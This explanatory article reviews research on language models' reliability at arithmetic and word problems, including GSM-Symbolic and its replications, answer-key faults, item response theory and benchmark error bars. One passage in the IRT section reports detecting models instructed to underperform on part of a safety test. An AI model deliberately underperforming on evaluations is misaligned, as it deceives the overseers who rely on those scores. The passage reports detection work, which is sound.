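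The tests by Kelly and colleagues on late-2026 models support the same conclusion. Switching to low effort made GPT-6.2 Astra far less reliable on mathematical and symbolic tasks but barely affected Gemini 4 Neon. However, at low effort GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of only 14 tokens of reasoning across all the tasks, while Neon used 787. Companies count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold gap. The earlier GPT-6 Astra used 65 tokens at low effort and lost less than one percentage point on the mathematical and symbolic tasks, so a few lines of working may be enough for tasks this simple.

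Only three of the 40 task families in that group are plain arithmetic, so Astra's score of 98.3% at its highest effort doesn't measure how reliably it does everyday sums. It does suggest that the best models of late 2026 don't often get short sums wrong when they have room to reason.

Writing out the steps doesn't prevent every mistake. Kelly and colleagues looked at 132 cases in which a model made a mistake following a simple text procedure, 111 of them from small, fast models. In 42 of these cases, the model reached the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

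Breaking a long problem into parts also helps. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro use fixed rules to multiply long strings of symbols. When the model handled the whole string at once, its accuracy fell to 50% at about 80 symbols. When it split the string in two and combined the results, accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 136 symbols, and with three parts, 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this benefit because it often made mistakes combining the parts.

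A simpler remedy is to let the model run code. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could do so in the long-addition test, it usually wrote a short program to find the sum, and most of its errors disappeared. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or when it copied the result incorrectly. A product that always sends arithmetic to a calculator would prevent the first kind of error, but it would prevent the second only if it also inserted the result into the answer instead of having the model copy it.

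Ordinary work can involve as many columns as adding two 50-digit numbers, which few people ever do. A model that adds fifty five-digit invoices one after another works through about 250 columns, and a single missed carry would make the total wrong. Neither addition study tested such lists, so it is uncertain whether errors would build up in the same way. A spreadsheet would also be a better tool for that many invoices.

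### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Mistakes in long addition would do little harm if models failed only where people expected them to, because users would know to check. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was true of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Their five kinds of task included 3,142 sums with numbers of up to 100 digits, each in 15 different wordings. They measured how hard a sum was for people by its number of carries, after a survey showed that this matched what people expected to find hard.

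Models got worse as tasks became harder for people, but no family had a range of easy tasks on which its models never failed. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. The researchers say that a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =". Easy addition was one of the safer areas, because people could usually tell when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, so the error rates describe an earlier generation of models.

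Later work has mixed results. The strongest evidence that people and models find different tasks hard is the negative correlation that Kelly and colleagues found between human and model accuracy across 19 categories of task. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models. The people and the models answered partly different sets of tasks, all written to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is comparable. In the final test, tasks that all four human raters solved were no easier for models (89% correct) than tasks that only three solved (93%).

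Human and model difficulty matched more closely in *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, where models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, got 17.8% of the puzzles right when all three human judgments were wrong, and 46.8% when all three were right. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people had gotten wrong every time.

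Much of this evidence makes sense if people and models agree about which examples of a task are harder, but not about which tasks are harder. More digits and more carries make a sum harder for both. But most people would find it easier to replace every letter in a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet than to add very long numbers. In tests by Hou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on this letter task fell to 50% at only 16 letters, although it had reached 244 digits in addition.

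Writing an olympiad proof and adding 80-digit numbers are different kinds of task, so a model's success or failure at one is weak evidence of how well it does the other.

Not all the findings fit this explanation. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) used models' right and wrong answers to infer how hard test questions were for them, and found a poor match with how hard the questions were for people. The match was even worse than when the models judged the difficulty themselves. The models were also bad at predicting their own mistakes, with most scoring near 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking a model whether it is likely to get a question wrong is therefore a poor substitute for checking its answer.

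## When a model fails an easy word problem, what has failed?

When a model gets a long addition wrong, the mistake is the model's, because a sum has only one answer. A wrong answer to a word problem is harder to interpret. The model may have reasoned badly or imperfectly recalled a similar problem, or the question may have had more than one reasonable answer.

The best-known dispute about this began in October 2024, when a group mostly from Apple altered some GSM8K questions and found that models' scores fell. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Later studies have blamed much of the drop on the altered questions.

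### Memorised answers

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so contamination could explain high scores on it. To test for this, Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). In one problem, Lee buys six shares at \$40 each and wants to make \$24 in total. Each share has to rise by \$4, so the selling price is \$44.

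A gap between a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is informative only if the two tests are equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier.

Some models still did up to 8% worse on it. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the questions. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap.

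Even the models that had probably memorised some answers could solve new problems. The score of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% on GSM1k, but it still solved more than half of the problems. So memorisation added a little to some scores in 2024, but it can't explain how the best models got nearly everything right.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 GSM8K questions and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4% and Google's Gemma 2 9B from 87% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o hardly changed (95% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

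Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a pupil who understood a problem wouldn't be confused by a new name. It is harder to show that the models were confused. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, but the original analysis treated each model's score on the 100 questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published on ICLR Blogposts, criticised the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that their results are not significant on the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner would get a renamed question right whenever it got the original right, so the variation is itself a sign of weak reasoning. That is a reasonable standard for reliability, but a solver that reasons well and makes occasional mistakes would fail it too.

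Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, using a method that allows for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

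The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's loss disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that it had set the problems up correctly but made mistakes in the calculations. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training. All 20 models were small. The test also had only 100 original questions, so it could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

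Making the questions longer had a clearer effect. In one question, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs \$31. In the longest version, the price drops again to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and bills over \$10 get a 25% discount, so an hour costs \$18. With two extra conditions like these, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, went from 92.7% to 94.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the steep drops as a sign of pattern matching, but extra steps also give a solver more chances to make a mistake.

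### New wording

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) took 130 competition problems at about high-school level and changed the story, the names and the letters used for unknowns, while keeping the numbers and answers the same. They had two models write four new versions of each problem and checked the results by hand. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, equivalent to one question in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse on the new versions. Claude Opus lost 3.3 percentage points, and two very small models lost 9.6 and 11.5.

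Some of these losses may come from faults in the new versions. In one original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and each earns the same amount per dog. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same if Denali took on $4x$ more dogs as it would be if $x$ of Nate's dogs went to Denali. Therefore

$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x},$$

and $x$ is 5. In a new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The question compares Alice's first editions with Bob's signed copies, first if Alice acquires $4y$ more first editions and then if Bob gives Alice $y$ signed copies. But a signed copy isn't necessarily a first edition. If Bob's are not, the gift leaves Alice with 16 first editions, and the equation becomes

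$$\frac{16+4y}{12} = \frac{16}{12-y},$$

which gives $y = 8$. The answer key still says 5.

Kirtane and colleagues chose this style of rewording after a trial on a single problem, apparently this one. GPT-4o solved both the original and a version with library books instead of dogs in all five attempts. It failed all five attempts at a version about two farmers who grow different crops, and got only one of five right when the problem was about Alice and Bob's books. In both of these versions, the second person hands over a different kind of thing from what the first person owns. The researchers took the low scores as evidence that models are sensitive to wording, but GPT-4o may have answered the question as written. It is unclear how many of the 520 new versions have a similar fault.

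Other failures are clearly the model's. In one problem, a professor picks six different lottery numbers from 1 to 46 whose product is a power of ten, and the winning ticket also meets this condition. Such a ticket must contain 1, 5, 10 and 25, plus either 2 or 20 and either 4 or 40. There are four such tickets, so the professor has a 1 in 4 chance of winning. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave this answer to the original problem but counted only two tickets in a version with a different professor and a longer explanation. We can't tell from one pair of answers whether the wording or chance made the difference.

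### Irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* got its most striking result by adding a clause that doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

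GPT-4o scored 63.1% on questions like this, compared with 94.9% without the extra clause. The best model, o1-preview, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

Some of the mistakes are harder to excuse than the one about the small kiwis, which a reader might expect to matter because the question mentions them. In another question, Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost \$6.75 each, 10 notebooks at \$11 each and a ream of paper at \$19. The question asks how much he should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is \$291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered \$261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

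Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two models eight solved examples in which the right answer ignored an irrelevant clause. If the models had only been unsure what the questioner wanted, the examples should have helped. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This is good evidence that at least some small models of 2024 had a real weakness in handling irrelevant information.

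### The 2026 repeat

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses modeled on the three published examples. On the 945 usable questions, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024.

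GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, scores fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Progress in AI can't explain the difference from the original study, because GPT-4o lost 32 points there and almost nothing here.

Some of the rejected clauses did change the correct answer. One said that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A careful solver would take three points off the total, but the answer key left the total unchanged. One clause that passed described a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a question about a smaller order.

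The audit may also have removed fair questions. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause saying that some bags had held 8 kilograms each "last season", but it accepted one about unpaid days off in February in a question about a later period. Both clauses are irrelevant because they describe an earlier period. The question about Liam's school supplies has the same form, so the audit might have rejected it too, even though o1-preview's answer was clearly wrong. If GPT-5.5 flags as ambiguous the same clauses that other models misuse, the audit will remove real failures along with bad questions.

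Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and passed 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two auditors agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores didn't fall significantly on either auditor's selection, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness. But both auditors are language models and may make the same mistakes, so people should judge the clauses instead.

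The small number of remaining questions is less of a problem. A score near 95% on 117 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the repeat could have missed a drop of a few points but not a drop of 30 points.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 GSM8K questions and used automatic checks to confirm that the added sentences were irrelevant. In the scores below, heavily altered questions count more than lightly altered ones.

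| Model | Original questions | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

The two stronger models did well, which supports the replication's main finding. GPT-4o mini lost 21 points on sentences that had passed the checks, so ambiguity probably does not fully explain the 2024 drops in scores.

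### Planks, sheep and goats

Researchers in mathematics education have long used problematic word problems, like the one about taxis for 50 guests, to study a different mistake, in which pupils leave out something that matters. Suppose Steve wants to cut 1-metre planks from four planks that are each 2.5 metres long. He can cut only two from each, with half a metre left over, so he gets eight. Dividing the total length of 10 metres by 1 metre gives ten, which ignores the offcuts. Ten would be correct if he were filling one-litre bottles from four 2.5-litre containers of water.

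Another classic word problem has no answer. There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and the question is how old the captain is. In a 1980 study, 78% of first- and second-graders calculated an age from the two numbers, for example by adding them to get 36.

In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models 287 problems, five times each, and marked all 7,175 answers by hand. They divided the problems into four types.

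| Type | Problems | Example | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | 36 cookies shared equally among 4 bags | The correct calculation |
| Contextual | 27 | Steve's planks | One that allows for the real situation |
| Weird | 20 | The number of female unicorns in Scotland | Anything but a wrong calculation |
| Nonsensical | 27 | The captain's age | A refusal, or an answer that repairs the problem |

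OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 standard problems in all five runs. These included problems from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, who had averaged 41% on those problems. The researchers had also written 20 new problems with the same mathematics as the PISA ones but different settings, and o3 got all of those right too, so it evidently didn't need the familiar wording.

The models did worse on 39 classic problems from education research, nearly all of them contextual or nonsensical. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 80.0% of the time, o3 79.5%, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 51.3%. On the nonsensical problems from all sources, o3 computed an answer anyway 29% of the time.

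Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models don't make sense of word problems. They argue that a model turns the text directly into a solution by predicting likely words, without first building a picture of the situation. But 85% of o3's answers to contextual problems took the real situation into account, which is hard to explain if the model never represents that situation.

The researchers' other explanation is more convincing. Models train mostly on standard problems with a single numerical answer, so they learn to expect one every time. The instructions may have strengthened this expectation, since the researchers told each model only, "You're solving a mathematical word problem". Pupils can also give an answer they know is absurd because they think the teacher wants a number. A computed age for the captain therefore doesn't show whether a pupil or a model has misunderstood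 the story or is just following the habits of school mathematics.

### When a detail should count

Mirzadeh and colleagues marked models wrong for acting on an odd detail, while Strohmaier and colleagues marked them wrong for ignoring one. No simple rule works for both kinds of problem, because a model that uses every number will subtract the small kiwis, and a model that always does the obvious calculation will answer that Steve gets ten planks. To get both right, the model has to think about the objects themselves and recognise that a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, but two half-metre offcuts don't count as a one-metre plank.

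The two criticisms are more alike than they first appear. School word problems nearly always have an answer and rarely include unnecessary numbers. A model that relies on these patterns will wrongly subtract the kiwis, cut ten planks, and add the sheep to the goats.

This also weakens the main argument of *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, that a model can reasonably assume a questioner mentions a detail for a reason. By the same logic, someone who mentions sheep and goats before asking the captain's age wants them added together, but hardly anyone would defend the answer 36. The argument works for the basketball question, where the reviewed baskets could change the score, but not for the question that mentions last year's prices when Liam is paying today's.

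The conflict affects ordinary benchmarks too. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, expecting them to be standard, but classified nine as nonsensical and 17 as weird. SVAMP's answer key gives a number for every problem. On the nine nonsensical ones, pointing out the flaw therefore counts as wrong under SVAMP's key, while computing the expected number counts as wrong under Strohmaier and colleagues' marking. By their marking, o3 gave acceptable answers to 91.6% of the sample, slightly below the 93.2% for GPT-4o mini, a weaker model. Training a model to match SVAMP's key would encourage the habit that the education researchers criticise.

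### What to accept as a right answer

If a question has two reasonable readings and the answer key accepts only one, the score partly measures whether the model guesses the writer's reading. Accepting either answer would be fairer, as long as the model makes its reading clear, but most final-answer tests can't do this. The marking programs used for HELM, GSM-Symbolic and the repeat of GSM-Symbolic can take the last number in a response as the answer. If a model replied that Oliver has 190 kiwis, or 185 without the small ones, such a program would record 185 and mark it wrong, even though a person might find that reply more useful than either number alone.

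Asking for clarification is another reasonable response, and Golsefid's test gives credit for it. In one part of the study, Golsefid altered questions so that they no longer had an answer. A model earned full marks for asking for a missing quantity or pointing out an impossible premise, and no marks for confidently giving a number.

All four models scored 92% to 95% when essential information was missing and 78% to 90% when a question cited fabricated evidence. But when the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored only 7% to 8%, and Phi-4-mini scored 47%. Models seem much better at detecting missing numbers than at detecting numbers that make no sense. o3 behaved similarly in Strohmaier and colleagues' test, where refusals came mostly on problems like the captain's age, in which the numbers obviously have nothing to do with the question.

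The exact percentages may be unreliable, because GPT-4o mini marked the answers. It was one of the models that almost never objected to an impossible premise, so it may also have been poor at recognising a valid objection. Golsefid asked every model to end with a number in a fixed format, which discourages refusals. But this instruction can't be the main cause of the low scores, since the models had the same instruction when they spotted missing information.

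Asking for clarification should count as a right answer when the missing fact would change the result and someone is there to supply it. Answering one extra message is much less trouble for a customer than ordering the wrong number of planks. If a program sends the question and nobody will read the reply, the model should state an assumption and solve the problem. Strohmaier and colleagues accepted answers that stated an assumption, even for nonsensical problems.

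But a model that rejects every question would get full marks on a test made up only of flawed ones, like the captain's age, even though it would be useless for dividing cookies among bags. A fair test has to mix flawed and sound questions without labelling them, and count an unnecessary request for clarification as an error. Golsefid's study comes close to this, because most of its 4,473 altered questions still have an answer, and a model that refuses to give it loses the point.

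## How the difficulty of a test changes what it can show

Even a test with sound questions and fair marking can be too hard or too easy for its purpose. Hard questions better show which of two strong models is ahead, while easy ones better show how often a strong model makes careless mistakes. A standard theory of testing shows how large this difference is.

### Ability, difficulty and information

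Item response theory (IRT), which specialists in testing developed for people, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. The discrimination $a$ sets how sharply that chance changes on either side of that point. With $a = 1$, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and a model six units above gets it right 99.75% of the time.

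A program estimates all these values together from a table of right and wrong answers. Difficulty here means difficulty for the models in the table, whereas Epoch AI's ten-point scale uses ratings of how hard problems are for people.

In statistics, the information in an answer is how much it reveals about ability. Under the two-parameter logistic model, it equals $a^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of a correct answer and $a$ is the question's discrimination. For a language model with ability $\theta = 2$ and questions with $a = 1$, a question of difficulty $b = 2$ gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, while one of difficulty $b = -4$ gives $0.9975 \times 0.0025$, or about 0.0025. One question matched to the language model's ability therefore gives about as much information as 100 of the easy ones.

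The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Thirty of the hard, matched questions provide total information of 7.5, which gives a standard error of 0.37 units. Thirty of the easy questions give a standard error of 3.7 units, which is useless for ranking. It would take about 3,000 easy questions to reduce the standard error to 0.37.

Researchers use this to shorten tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to recover a model's score on the full test, as long as each question was chosen to match the model's ability, estimated from its answers so far. This cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses questions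 in a similar way.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the same formula for MathArena's overall ranking. Running every model on every question would cost too much, so they fill in missing scores with the formula's predictions, which they calibrate using old competition results. They estimate that o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would score 17.6% on the current research questions. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%.

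### Careless slips

The formula implies that a strong enough model practically never fails an easy question. At 14 units above the difficulty, the predicted error rate is about one in a million. A model that sometimes drops a carry doesn't behave like that, and neither do people. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a ceiling $d$ to allow for this. Leaving out guessing, the chance becomes

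$$P = \frac{d}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

*Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* gives each question its own ceiling and describes it as a measure of "carelessness" on that question. For the dispute about language models, giving each model its own ceiling is more useful. A model with a ceiling of $d = 0.995$ gets wrong one in 200 of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, however easy they are.

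How many questions does it take to detect that slip rate? Suppose the tester already knows the model's ability and the questions' difficulty. The difference $D$ between the score with slips and the score without them should be at least two standard errors, which requires

$$n = \frac{4P(1-P)}{D^2}.$$

On matched questions, slips lower the expected score from 50% to 49.75%, a difference of 0.0025, so $n$ is $4 \times 0.25 / 0.0025^2 = 160{,}000$. On the easy questions, slips raise the error rate from 0.25% to 0.75%, and $n$ is only about 1,200. Detecting slips therefore takes more than 130 times as many matched questions as easy ones. In 1,200 easy questions, a model that never slips makes about three errors, and one that slips makes about nine. In 1,200 matched questions, slips lower the expected number of right answers from 600 to 597, but chance alone typically moves that number by about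 17 in either direction.

Even with these numbers of questions, the observed difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time. The calculation also favours the hard questions by assuming that the tester knows the model's ability. Overestimating that ability by 0.01 units would look the same as a slip rate of 0.5% on matched questions, whereas on the easy questions the overestimate would have to be about 1.1 units.

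Researchers who added a ceiling to their models have often gained little. Barton and Lord found that it improved the fit for only two of four datasets and generally left students' ability estimates unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a slip parameter didn't justify the extra complexity on any of their eight benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compared formulas with one to four parameters on language-model results and found no consistent pattern as the number of parameters grew.

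None of this rules out slips by models. If 192 models answer a question once each, a ceiling of 0.995 changes about one of their answers, which is easy to miss. The ceiling also has little influence on the ability estimates that most of these researchers wanted.

### Rankings that depend on the questions

Slips can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has more ability than model B but slips on 2% of its answers, while B never slips.

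| Model | Hard question ($b = 2$) | Easy question ($b = -4$) |
|---|---|---|
| A: ability 3, ceiling 0.98 | 71.6% | 97.9% |
| B: ability 1, ceiling 1 | 26.9% | 99.3% |

A is far ahead on hard questions, but on easy ones it makes about three times as many errors as B.

The usual forms of item response theory (IRT) can't represent a model that is better than another on hard problems but worse on easy ones. They use a single number for each model's ability, and all their other parameters describe the questions, so the more able model has the better chance on every question. A researcher who fits such a formula has assumed that skill on hard problems carries over to easy ones, and can't use the resulting ranking as evidence that it does.

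IRT offers a way to check the assumption. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. Someone who solves hard questions but fails easy ones gets an unusual value even if their total score is ordinary. In human exams, such a value can be a sign of cheating or carelessness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic on models they had instructed to be extremely cautious on part of a safety test. It flagged at least 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models.

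The same check could show whether models that are good at olympiad problems fail easy ones more often than their ability predicts. Public question-by-question results from the platform of Balunovic and colleagues cover 1,734 items and 104 test-takers. But the problems come from competitions, so the check would also need everyday-level questions.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, studied how the mix of difficulties affects comparisons. They fitted the simplest form of IRT, in which every question has the same discrimination, to 25 benchmarks, including the AIME papers of 2024 to 2026. They then scaled each benchmark's difficulties from 0 to 1 and measured how far its questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten of the 25 benchmarks.

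That distance limits how misleading a comparison can be. If the gap between two models changes steadily by 50 percentage points from the easiest questions to the hardest, a distance of 0.10 can distort the overall gap by at most 5 points. An even spread is only a default for testers who don't know where the models differ or which questions matter. A company that wants a model for routine invoices knows that easy questions matter most, and should give them most of the weight.

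Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps, which are stretches of difficulty with no questions. If a model improves only within a gap, its score may stay the same. They prove that, in the worst case, repeated runs can't reveal an improvement confined to a range no wider than the largest gap. To fill the gaps, they rewrote existing questions and added three to each benchmark, which reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

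Shortening a test to rank models more cheaply can create such a gap at the easy end. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every question on which all the models got the same result before fitting their formula. This doesn't affect the ranking, but in a reliability test it would remove the questions that every model got right and make the error rate look too high.

### The size of the error bars

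Many researchers report scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out methods for estimating it. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions, with one attempt at each, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that scores 95% on the 30 AIME questions from one year, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would require 475 questions, or almost 16 years of AIME papers.

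The standard-error approximation breaks down near a perfect score. Two standard errors on either side of 95% give a range from 87% to 103%, but no score can exceed 100%. An exact calculation for 29 right answers out of 30 gives a range from about 83% to 99.9%.

A perfect score needs a different method, since the formula gives a standard error of zero. If a model's true error rate is $p$, its chance of getting $n$ questions right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Error rates that would make this less than 5% are implausible, and the borderline is roughly

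$$p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about $-3$. A model that makes no errors on the 1,209 questions of the cleaned GSM8K could still have an error rate as high as 0.25%. With a perfect AIME score, its error rate on such problems could be nearly 10%. With a perfect score on the six problems of one IMO, the exact limit is 39%.

Dekoninck and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about proof contests, most of which have six to twelve problems. They say these contests can track the progress of the whole field but can't reliably compare one model with another.

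Some testers accept small sets of very hard questions because nobody could guess the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that difficulty doesn't make up for having few questions. A solution to one famous open problem would be convincing by itself, but a model will probably fail such a test, and the failure reveals almost nothing. Once models succeed on some of the questions, the usual statistics apply. A human interviewer can learn a lot from a few hard problems by following the candidate's reasoning, but most tests of language models record only whether the answer is right, even after hours of work, which is a reason to mark proofs.

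Comparing two models on the same questions does more to help tell them apart than making the questions harder. Similar models tend to find the same questions difficult, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. If two models score around 50% and the tester treats their scores as unrelated, the gap has to be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing them question by question, and averaging several answers to each, lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

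### Errors in the answer key

A model that gets 0.4% of its answers wrong makes about five errors on 1,300 easy questions. If the answer key contains five wrong answers, a model that makes no errors would get about the same score, so a tester who hasn't checked the key can't detect an error rate smaller than the key's own.

A wrong answer in the key also acts as a ceiling, because even the best model can't be expected to match it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this to find faulty questions. They fitted Barton and Lord's formula, with a separate ceiling for each question, to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each question, they tested whether more able models are less likely to match the key, which is the warning sign Truong and colleagues used.

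GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious questions by comparing the judgments of several strong models. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, it judged the answer key wrong for 95% of the rest. In multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, the method flagged five of about 1,300 questions and 21 of about 4,900, roughly 0.4% of each. People who cleaned GSM8K removed a larger share, 8.3%, probably because they also caught more of the ambiguous questions.

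A flagged question isn't always faulty. Land and Bikel warn that strong models sometimes give the same tempting wrong answer, while weak models, guessing almost at random, get the question right more often than strong ones do.

Repeated runs help to separate a model's slips from errors in the answer key. A slip usually disappears on another run, but a strong model loses the point nearly every time if the key is wrong. Real misunderstandings also recur, so someone still has to read the questions that a model fails repeatedly.

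### What repeated runs can fix

Wang separates two sources of error in a score. A model's answers vary when it tries the same question again, and the score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Repeating the test reduces only the first kind of error.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with the greatest variation on the 2024 AIME. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation on that test can't exceed about 9 points, which is the figure for a model with a 50% chance of answering each of the 30 questions correctly. The 15 points are more likely to be the difference between the best and worst runs.

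Two later studies suggest more moderate variation between runs on the same exam. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model averaged 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for averages of eight runs. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points for averages of 32 runs. Averaging $k$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so these results imply a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 points for a single run, or one to two questions.

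The first of these studies gives enough detail to separate Wang's two sources. At 27.7% accuracy on 30 questions, the total standard error of a single run is 8.2 points. The variation between runs is $2.0 \times \sqrt{8}$, or about 5.7 points. Since the squares add up, the choice of questions contributes

$$\sqrt{8.2^2 - 5.7^2} \approx 5.9$$

points. Averaging eight runs lowers the total from 8.2 to 6.2 points, and no number of further runs can bring it below 5.9.

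Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the chance effect of which questions were chosen cancels out. Wang found that variation between runs was usually the larger source of error in such comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. When they retested several small models with recent training improvements, the gains on the AIME fell within the normal variation of the original model's scores.

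A test's set-up can affect scores as much as luck does. In the same study, changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different hardware moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. Averaging more runs doesn't correct for differences in set-up between testers. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that some models' scores vary much more between runs than others', so a single run measures some models more reliably than others.

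An average score doesn't show whether a model's errors are spread across many questions or concentrated on a few. Vals AI's top score of 98.13%, from eight runs on 60 AIME questions, corresponds to nine wrong answers out of 480. If the nine errors are on nine different questions, the model can solve everything on the test but occasionally slips, and the standard error is about 0.6 points. If eight of the errors are on one question, either the model never solved it or the answer key is wrong, and the standard error is about 1.7 points. The next two models each scored 96.88%, or 15 wrong answers. That gap of 1.25 points could be meaningful in the first case but not in the second.

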